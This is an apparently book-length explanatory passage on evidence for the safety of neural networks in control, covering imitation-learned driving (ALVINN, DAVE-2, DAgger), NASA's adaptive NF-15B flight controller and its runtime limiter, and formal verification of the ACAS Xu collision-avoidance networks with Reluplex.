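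He dealt with the first problem by shifting every image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 cm, and adjusting the correct steering direction to match. Including the original, each image yielded 15 examples, which covered positions up to 1.75 m either side of the driver's. For the second problem, he kept a store of 200 examples. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five others chosen at random.

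After this training the van drove itself at 20 mph, its top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and they drove the van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult junction. According to VisionBib's computer vision bibliography (*15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*), ALVINN later drove at 55 mph on highways in light traffic.

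### DAVE-2

The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more data and computing power. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a convolutional network with nine layers and about 250,000 weights. The network takes the image from one forward-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. This value passes smoothly through zero as the car goes from a left turn to a right turn.

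The team had collected about 72 hours of human driving by March 2016, mostly in New Jersey, during the day and at night, in sun, fog, rain and snow. They trained the network only on stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, and gave extra weight to bends.

DAVE-2 learned to recover from drifting off course much as ALVINN did. During data collection, two extra cameras, one to the left and one to the right, recorded off-centre views, and software generated further shifts and rotations from the nearest camera's image. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and buildings. The training label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

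Before going on the road, the team tested the network in a simulator built from recorded video. The simulator shifts each frame to match the position that the car would have reached under the network's steering, which closes the loop, although the recorded traffic cannot react to the car. Whenever the virtual car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts it back. Each intervention counts as six seconds of human driving:

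autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / seconds driven) × 100%

On a typical road test, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention.

This is impressive evidence of feasibility, since nobody had programmed the network to look for lane markings or the edge of the road, but it is weak evidence of safety. If a real intervention also takes six seconds, 98% autonomy means one intervention every five minutes. By the 3/n rule, ten miles without an intervention support only the claim that the rate is at most 0.3 per mile. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that they still needed to make the network more robust and find ways to verify its robustness. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, lists two questions behind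 the work: whether the approach could scale to production, and whether it could outperform more traditional methods.

### How small errors add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much errors can compound for a network that rarely errs on recorded driving.

Suppose that a drive lasts T steps and that each step has a cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the human, measured in situations that the human encounters. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

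J(network) ≤ J(human) + εT²

The square arises because the network has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε. That mistake can take the car into situations that no human example covers, where each of the up to T remaining steps may incur the maximum penalty.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 33 seconds at DAVE-2's 30 frames per second, the formula allows an extra cost of up to 1,000. That is already the maximum possible cost of 1,000 steps, so the formula provides no guarantee.

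The formula gives an upper bound, and a given network may do much better. A network that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of 368 of the 1,000 steps in trouble, while one that always recovers immediately spends an average of one. Both networks differ from the human in 0.1% of recorded situations, so testing them on recorded data would not reveal this difference.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

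1. Train a network on the human's driving.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the human for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting networks satisfies

J(network) ≤ J(human) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error on situations that the networks themselves reached. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action causes only one bad step, u is 1, and with the same numbers as before the extra cost is about 1, plus the constant, instead of 1,000.

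The guarantee depends heavily on u. If one wrong turn of the wheel sends the car off a cliff, the human can't undo it, so u is about as large as T and the ceiling is εT² again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore strong for errors a good driver could correct and weak for irreversible errors, which matter most in a safety case.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Training on more laps by a human expert did not help, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

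On a real road, DAgger's second step means letting a half-trained network steer, although the human can take the controls for part of each drive. The shifted images in ALVINN and DAVE-2 are an easier substitute because they show the road from the wrong position without anyone driving there. But they only cover errors in sideways position and heading, not other errors such as following another car too closely. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 research system from Waymo, went further by training on synthetically altered versions of recorded drives, some of which ended in collisions or off the road.

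### What changes when steering is continuous

Later theory showed that imitation can do better than εT² in some settings and much worse in others. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, discuss a favourable 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra for training with the log loss. This loss is a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the human's actual choice. With it, a longer task need not make imitation any worse, even if nobody corrects the network as it drives.

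That result suits choices from a list, such as words in a sentence or moves on a chessboard. It requires the network to reproduce the human's exact choice with high probability, which is unrealistic for a steering angle. If the human steers at 2 degrees and the network outputs 2.001, that counts as a different choice. Such mismatches will occur at almost every step, so ε in Ross and Bagnell's formula is close to 1.

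For continuous actions, it makes more sense to ask how large the errors are and whether they fade. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow even in exponentially stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially over time, as when a pendulum in thick oil comes to rest. In some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. At only 1% growth per step, an error of 0.1 mm would become 2.1 m after 1,000 steps.

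The proof relies on the imitator not knowing how the vehicle responds to commands. It uses two vehicles, each with its own expert driver, and too few demonstrations for the imitator to tell which vehicle it is in. The steering that steadies one vehicle destabilises the other. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. An imitator that learns to steer like either expert will therefore destabilise one of the two vehicles.

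In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors than the learned controllers at first, but eventually did better than all of them.

This worst-case result shows that such systems exist, but not that a car on a road is one of them. Plain imitation still works if the human's driving covers a wide enough range of situations. This gives some theoretical support to training the network on off-centre views, although software rather than a driver supplied the steering commands for those. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network chooses several actions at once and the car carries them all out before the network uses a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers both remedies. The obvious drawback of chunking on the road is that the car cannot respond to new observations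 during a chunk. At ten actions per second, a car moving at 20 m/s covers 16 m during a chunk of eight.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only by watching an expert can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. An engineer relying on imitation must therefore know something about the vehicle's dynamics, which may not be clear from the recordings.

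### Good scores and bad driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well a network's error on recorded data predicts its actual driving. In CARLA, a simulated town with traffic and pedestrians, they recorded 80 hours of driving by an automatic expert that had access to the exact position of everything. They trained a varied set of networks to steer and tested each on 25 trips, with the expert's rules controlling the throttle and brake.

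The correlation between a network's average error and its driving performance was surprisingly weak. Two networks with the same average error could drive very differently on the road, and one with a very low error could still drive catastrophically.

One reason is that an average does not depend on the order in which errors occur. Suppose the correct heading on a straight road is straight ahead. Network A points one degree left and one degree right in alternate frames, while network B always points half a degree to the right. B's mean squared error is a quarter of A's. At 10 m/s and ten frames per second, A wobbles by less than 2 cm, but B is 1.75 m off course after 20 seconds if its error stays the same.

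Codevilla and colleagues found that the scores became more informative when they tested the networks on pictures from cameras angled to the side. They also found measures whose correlation with driving performance was over 60% better than that of mean squared error. One measure they tried leaves out small errors and counts only how often the network would go left, right or straight on when the expert did.

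Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison in a harder test, on 36 longer CARLA routes with more towns and more kinds of infraction, and found an even lower correlation. They point out that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average reveals little about the rare moments that matter. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that a simple model with no vision scored competitively on a benchmark that uses recorded data.

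Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. They run each image through the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off, then weight its error by u^γ, where u is the variance of the outputs and γ is an adjustable constant. This raised the correlation by more than 13% over earlier measures in simulation, and by a larger margin on a radio-controlled car driving past pedestrians. Such a measure helps developers decide which network to try next, but it does not establish a limit on how often that network will crash.

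### Right answers for the wrong reason

A network can also match the human in every recording by relying on the wrong part of the picture. Suppose the camera sits inside the car and can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can then score almost perfectly on the recordings by braking when the light is on. But on the road, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so the network never starts braking. Held-out recordings from the same car would not reveal the fault.

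De Haan and colleagues, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), call this causal misidentification. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the dashboard light to show that more input data can make an imitator worse, because a network that couldn't see the light would have to look at the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues saw signs of the problem in natural imitation tasks but tested their solution only in simpler, synthetic versions. Researchers were still working on it in 2025, when *GABRIL* used records of where human experts were looking to guide a network's internal representation towards the things that prompted their actions.

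Pomerleau had already met a version of this problem with ALVINN. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. This rarely changes between images, so the network could have copied the input without using the current image. Pomerleau prevented this by feeding random values into that input during early training. He could do so because he knew which input the network might copy. With a modern camera image, engineers would have to find every feature that happens to correlate with the driver's actions.

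### An attempt at proof

Since testing can't rule out such faults, some researchers have tried to prove that a network always obeys a particular rule. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng and colleagues did this for a network that suggests how a car should move on a highway. Its inputs are the car's own speed profile, measurements of the nearest vehicle in each direction, and the condition of the road. Its output is a probability distribution over possible motions, such as slowing slightly and moving left.

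None of the inputs are pixels, so engineers can state a precise safety rule that the network must never output a large velocity to the left when a vehicle is on the left. Verification finds the greatest velocity to the left that the network could output in that situation. If this is low enough, the rule holds for the whole range of inputs examined.

Cheng and colleagues proved that some networks obeyed the rule, but others they had trained on the same data broke it. As with the lane-keeping functions f and g, the training data did not determine whether a network would obey the rule, so each network needed its own proof.

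Even a successful proof leaves some risks uncovered. The rule covers only vehicles on the left, not those on the right or in front. It also applies to each suggestion separately, so small movements can add up. A leftward velocity of 0.3 m/s might count as small, but after ten seconds it would have moved the car 3 m, most of the width of a lane. The proof also assumes the inputs are correct, so it offers no protection if the sensors miss the vehicle on the left.

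The more recent *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) includes the car's motion in the proof. It models straight-line highway driving in a logic that covers both the controller's decisions and the vehicles' continuous movement. The study examines two networks trained in a highway simulator and identifies all of their unsafe behaviours within that model. It also covers run-time monitoring as an alternative to verifying the network.

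## NASA's F-15: a neural network as the model of the aircraft

In a NASA research programme that began flying in 1999, a trained neural network supplied a conventional controller with a model of how an F-15 fighter responds to its controls, whereas ALVINN and DAVE-2 chose steering commands directly. NASA wanted to help pilots land aircraft that had lost a control surface through a failure or combat damage. A flight control system normally computes its commands from a model of the intact aircraft, so serious damage makes the model wrong. According to NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a major failure leaves such a system "virtually worthless".

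The test aircraft, an NF-15B, had no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Its computers moved two tail surfaces called stabilators, which provide most of the control in pitch (nose up or down) and roll. The aircraft also had canards, small extra surfaces ahead of the wings.

### How a wrong derivative becomes a wrong command

The model consisted of stability and control derivatives. Each one describes how much a force or moment changes when one aspect of the aircraft's state, or the position of one control surface, changes slightly. An important one is C_mα, the change in pitching moment per degree of angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

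Here is a constructed example with simple numbers. Let α be the number of degrees by which the angle of attack exceeds its steady value, and δ the tail deflection in degrees. Then

pitch acceleration = M_α · α + M_δ · δ.

M_α is C_mα converted into degrees per second squared. Suppose the designer wants the nose to return with an acceleration of −6α, and the model gives M_α = −4 and M_δ = 10. The aircraft's own stability provides −4α, so the tail must supply −2α, and the controller sets δ = −0.2α. If M_α is really −2, the correct command is δ = −0.4α. With the nose 5 degrees too high, the controller moves the tail by 1 degree instead of 2, and the nose returns with two-thirds of the intended acceleration.

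Feedback makes this error tolerable, because the tail keeps correcting as long as the nose is too high. But if damage had made M_α = +3, the same command would leave a net acceleration of +α, and the nose would keep swinging farther from its steady position.

The F-15's controller did a larger version of this calculation. It repeatedly used the current derivatives to solve an equation for the gains, the constants that turn errors into surface commands. The solution was the set of gains that best balanced accurate tracking against control effort. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes the neural network that supplied the derivatives, which replaced many tables of aerodynamic data. Its inputs were the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, its angles to the airflow and the positions of its control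 surfaces. Engineers trained the network before flight, and its weights stayed fixed.

### The wrong nozzles

The aircraft flew 15 times with this arrangement in 1999. NASA told FlightGlobal that the system had worked extremely well overall, although it "overshot a bit" in pitch and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

The cause was that the engineers had trained the network on aerodynamic values for an aircraft with square engine nozzles, while the NF-15B had round ones. Nobody noticed until the flights were over. The value of C_mα later obtained from flight measurements differed from the network's by more than 50% of the network's value. Yet NASA's 2002 fact sheet lists "correct online stability data" among the 1999 flights' demonstrated results.

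Testing the network against held-out values from the same tables could not have found this mistake, because those values also described the wrong aircraft. A mathematical proof that the network reproduced the tables would have succeeded despite the mistake, because the network copied them accurately. Only handling problems in flight exposed the error.

When the programme resumed in 2001, NASA left the error in place to see whether new software could find it. An identification algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and a second network learned how these estimates differed from the first network's values in each flight condition. During flights in the summer of 2003, the computers recorded the second network's corrections without sending them to the controller.

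The algorithm found the error in C_mα consistently, with corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024 in two automated manoeuvres. Its corrections to the vertical force per degree of angle of attack were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. It also estimated only 13 of the 26 derivatives, because a pilot's inputs move several surfaces together, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. When Williams-Hayes put the measured pitch corrections into a simulator, the predicted handling improved from the second-best standard level to the best. This is good evidence that the algorithm could detect a wrong model, but the flights did not test what would happen if the controller acted on the corrections.

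### A second generation that adapted in flight

The second generation did not try to identify what had changed. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into the motion a well-behaved aircraft would make. The controller then used simplified equations of motion to calculate which surface positions would produce that motion, and a PID controller corrected the remaining error. Three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw (nose left or right), added further corrections.

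In their flight version, these networks were much simpler than the word suggests. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe each one as essentially a sum of inputs b₁, b₂ and so on, each multiplied by a weight:

correction = W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + …

The three networks had 23 weights between them and no inner layers. Nobody supplied correct answers in advance. Instead, the software changed each weight every 0.0125 seconds by

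ΔW = −G · (e · b + L · |e| · W) · 0.0125,

where e is a measure of the tracking error and G sets the speed of learning. The first term in the brackets changes the weight in the direction that should reduce the error, and the second, scaled by L, keeps the weight from growing too large. To stop the networks from reacting to every small error, the engineers added dead zones, ranges within which an error caused no learning. They set each one at 120% of the errors they saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure.

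### What the pilots found

In 2006, two pilots tested the system with two kinds of failure, both simulated in software. One froze the left stabilator at its steady position or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching moment and also made the aircraft roll. The other reduced or reversed the canards' response to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

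The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 are Level 1, the best handling level, and a rating of 7 is Level 3. The table shows their ratings for holding position precisely, as reported by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

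| Simulated failure | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard response reversed and halved | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator frozen in its steady position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator frozen 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator frozen 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

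The networks helped with the canard failure in this task but not reliably with the frozen stabilator. Pilot B's two ratings of 7 reflect pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging. In a harder task, tracking a turning target at 3 g, both his pitch and roll ratings with the stabilator frozen 2 degrees away also got worse when the networks were learning.

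The pilots also adapted. Pilot A's first flight with a frozen stabilator went badly, so the networks had much to improve, but a fault ended it before he could switch on the learning. By his next attempt, he could fly the damaged aircraft well without the networks' help. He had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which Bosworth and Williams-Hayes say could affect how the networks' weights adjusted.

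Researchers traced Pilot B's oscillation by freezing the weights at their recorded values in a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed the roll command into the pitch correction. This weight reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. Raising a different weight, in the roll network, would have fixed the problem with no apparent drawback. That weight barely changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond, but it could also make the system too sensitive.

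Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports more favourable results for the canard failure. With the canard response multiplied by −1.5 and without learning, the aircraft would have become unstable if the pitch feedback had weakened by 18%. With the networks learning, the feedback would have had to weaken by 44%. However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and strengthened the feedback further. Too much feedback can also destabilise an aircraft or make its structure vibrate, but the learning rule responded only to tracking error and did not measure how close the aircraft was to instability.

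*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, a later NASA report by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, concludes that the system showed potential against destabilising damage but brought "little or no improvement" after simulated control surface failures and was prone to pilot-induced oscillation.

### What protected the aircraft

The conventional flight computers had four redundant channels, but the learning software ran on a single experimental computer. The engineers worried most about a runaway command that would drive a control surface to its limit and hold it there.

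The first protection was a table of limits on quantities such as speed, altitude, angle of attack and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded one, the system reverted to the conventional control laws. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, shows why these limits were not enough. In a simulated runaway in pitch, the system disengaged at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In roll, the aircraft never reached the acceleration limit, so the system stayed engaged.

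The engineers then added a "floating limiter", a window around the network's current command. The command could change at any speed within the window, but the window could move only slowly. This allowed small, rapid corrections and large, gradual ones, but not large, sudden ones. If the command stayed against the edge of the window, the limiter stopped the network's learning and disengaged the network after a fraction of a second (0.1 seconds in pitch). With the limiter, the same simulated runaway peaked at about 2.3 g.

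The limiter caught dangerous commands before they moved the aircraft far. It did not prevent Pilot B's oscillation, because the commands involved were not large or sudden enough to trigger it. In simulations of the largest failures, it also occasionally disengaged a working network moments after the network was engaged.

As further protection during tests, the control room confirmed each switch selection, and the pilot had three ways to disengage the system. Engineers also ruled out a test if further simulation still showed that a runaway would put more than 80% of the design load on the structure.

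This is the Simplex principle from the railway proposal, with the conventional control laws as the trusted fallback. The F-15 tests met its requirement for a working fallback because the failures existed only in software, so disengaging the experimental system gave the pilot an undamaged aircraft. After real damage, however, the fallback would be the fixed control system that NASA had called virtually worthless. The tests could not show what the safest response to a misbehaving network would be in that case.

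### Fixed weights and learning weights

A network with fixed weights computes u = f(x), and engineers can test or analyse f before flight. If the weights adapt, the command is u = f(x, W), where the weights W depend on everything that has happened since the network began learning. Two pilots facing the same failure can therefore get different controllers, as the F-15 ratings illustrate. The F-15's weights could change 80 times a second, and strictly speaking, each change would restart the network's count of accident-free distance, as retraining does.

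An adapting controller can still be analysed. Larson and colleagues cite a proof that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded, but a bounded error may be too large, and Pilot B's oscillation stayed within the bound. Larson and colleagues also describe thorough software testing, with results compared at each stage from the original design to the flight hardware. Those comparisons show that the computer runs the learning rule correctly, but not that the rule will produce good weights after damage nobody has simulated.

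Developers at the time had to assemble their own methods for such systems. *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks*, a 2007 book by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, covers both fixed and adaptive networks. It follows IEEE 1012, a general standard for checking software, and describes the tasks for each stage from requirements to operation. This makes the work easier to plan and audit, but completing every task does not establish a failure rate.

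Kurd, Kelly and Austin, writing in the same period, considered evidence about the development process weak unless it addressed a specific hazard, and wanted arguments about what the network itself would do. They noted that networks generally had only advisory roles and that the standard IEC 61508 allowed them in safety-critical systems only at SIL 1, the lowest integrity level. NASA could give the F-15's network a larger role because the F-15 was a research aircraft flown by test pilots, with a conventional system in reserve.

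One proposal sets four criteria for an acceptably safe network: it should represent the desired function safely, behave predictably and repeatably while learning, tolerate faulty inputs, and never produce a hazardous output.

A modern deep network can easily meet the predictability criterion if its weights stay fixed in service, because what it learned in training then cannot change. European aviation guidance has started with such networks. A network can also meet the ban on hazardous outputs if a separate monitor can recognise them, as the floating limiter could recognise sudden commands. The ban is much harder to meet for a network that detects obstacles, as with the Moscow trains.

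The other two criteria remain difficult to meet. Kurd, Kelly and Austin wanted engineers to look inside the network to establish that it represented the right function, and they favoured "hybrid" networks that could be converted into readable rules. A deep network with millions of weights cannot be converted this way. For a small network, formal verification can sometimes replace this inspection, provided that someone can specify the right function, and the nozzle mistake shows that people can get this wrong. Because of adversarial examples, the criterion for faulty inputs may be the hardest of the four to meet for networks that process images.

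### Later learned models

Some later research has made fixed networks better at handling changing conditions. In *Neural network vehicle models for high-performance automated driving* (2019), Spielberg, Brown and colleagues trained a network to predict a car's motion from a short history of its movements and commands. In an experimental car driven close to the limits of tyre grip, a controller using this network performed better than the same controller with a physical model. After training on data from dry roads and snow, the network made suitable predictions for each surface with fixed weights and no separate estimate of friction, because the car's recent motion contains information about the surface. This approach works for the kinds of surface in the training data, whereas the F-15's designers wanted to handle damage that nobody had recorded.

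*Neural-Fly enables rapid learning for agile flight in strong winds* (2022), by O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, describes a drone controller that uses a deep network trained before flight. The network provides a set of fixed functions that describe how wind pushes the drone, and in flight the controller adjusts only the coefficients that weight them. The adapting part is therefore a weighted sum, as it was on the F-15, and the researchers could prove that the tracking error shrinks to within a bound. The size of that bound depends on how well the fixed functions can represent the forces on the drone, and there is no guarantee that they can represent the effects of damage absent from the training flights.

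## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a small network

The F-15's first network replaced tables of aerodynamic data. Researchers later tried using networks to replace a table of decisions in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the successor to TCAS, the warning system that all large airliners must carry. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second.

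The designers of ACAS X set a large penalty for a near collision and a much smaller one for an alert, and assigned probabilities to the ways the aircraft might move. An optimisation program then calculated a score for each advisory in each situation on a grid. In flight, the system looks up the situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest score, instead of following hand-written rules such as "turn right if the intruder is on the left".

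Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the size of a table with these seven dimensions at over 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers with limited memory.

The replacement consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and outputs five scores. Each has about 13,000 weights, and the full set has about 600,000, which fit in less than 3 MB.

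This case suits formal verification unusually well because the networks are tiny, every input is a physical quantity, and the table gives a correct answer at every grid point. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks because faults could lie between the tested points.

### Turning a property into a search

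A verifier proves a property by searching for an input that breaks it. If the search is exhaustive and finds nothing, the property holds. The search is possible because a ReLU has only two modes. When off, it outputs zero, and when on, it passes its input through unchanged. Once the verifier assumes a mode for every unit, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can solve the resulting inequalities.

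Here is a network with two hidden units, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four combinations of modes:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that produce this | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x from 0 to 1 | x |
| Off | On | x from −1 to 0 | −x |
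| On | On | x = 0 only | 0 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 only | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every row, which proves the property for the infinitely many inputs in the range. But each extra unit doubles the number of rows, so a network with 300 units needs 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for backup controllers). The simplex method starts with a guess and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex does the same, but also allows a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input.

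Reluplex can check whether any x between 0 and 1 gives the same network an output of at least 0.5. It starts by setting every variable to zero. The output y is then too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and, since y = h₁ + h₂, raises h₁ to 0.5 too. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is inconsistent, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should. Every constraint holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without considering the four rows separately.

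Reluplex splits a unit into its two modes only after repairing it five times. It also tracks the range of each unit's input. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit can't be off and the second can't contribute anything, so neither needs splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the modes of all the others.

The researchers compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple test questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers answered none of the questions, two answered two each, and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

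### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that a sensible system should have. Some applied to most of the 45 networks and others to only one. The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
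| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
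| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a violation and five ran out of time. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

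The second property failed for 35 networks, but the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the requirement. An engineer who reclassifies a failure in this way needs a good independent reason, or else the requirements will gradually be changed to match whatever the network does.

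When checking the eighth property, Reluplex found a fault in the network, an input for which its output differed from the table's. This confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network, which would mean repeating every proof for that network.

The successful proofs cover only limited parts of the networks' input spaces. The third property covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. It applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead and on an almost exactly opposite course, with both aircraft flying close to their maximum speeds. The seventh property covers the whole input space of its network, and it is the only one that produced no answer.

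Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning that the advisory should not change when every input moves by at most δ. In three of the five situations they chose, the advisory was stable for δ up to 0.1, the largest value they tried. In the other two, they found an input within 0.05 that produced a different advisory. Some such changes are unavoidable, because a system that chooses between five advisories has to switch somewhere.

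### Quicker bounds, and the problem of rounding

An alternative to exact search is to calculate limits on the output. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through each layer. In the two-unit example, x runs from −1 to 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These limits are correct, but they don't prove that y stays below 1, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both be large at once.

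Linear bounds keep some of this information. For an input z between −1 and 1, the value of max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without considering any cases. Intervals would also succeed if the verifier first cut the range of x at zero and dealt with the halves separately.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off between exact search and bounds. Exact search can determine whether a property is true or false, but it often takes too much computation for large networks. Bounds can be computed for larger networks, but when they fail to prove a property, the reason may be a fault in the network or bounds that are too loose.

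Many tools now combine the two approaches. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for network verifiers, includes the ACAS Xu networks among its benchmarks. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won in 2021 and in several later years, computes linear bounds and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks.

All of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. An onboard computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so the order of addition slightly affects its scores. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the aircraft receives.

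The verifier, Reluplex, also rounds, using floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, according to Katz and colleagues. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots (its basic rearrangement of the equations) and rebuilds the equations if the error exceeds one millionth. The researchers acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer, so "held" in the table means that the property held unless a rounding error caused a wrong result.

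In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard used rounding error to construct images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified it as robust for those inputs. An engineer can guard against this by proving a stronger property, for instance that the best advisory leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. That requires a reliable limit on the error for the actual aircraft computer.

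### Following the aircraft through an encounter

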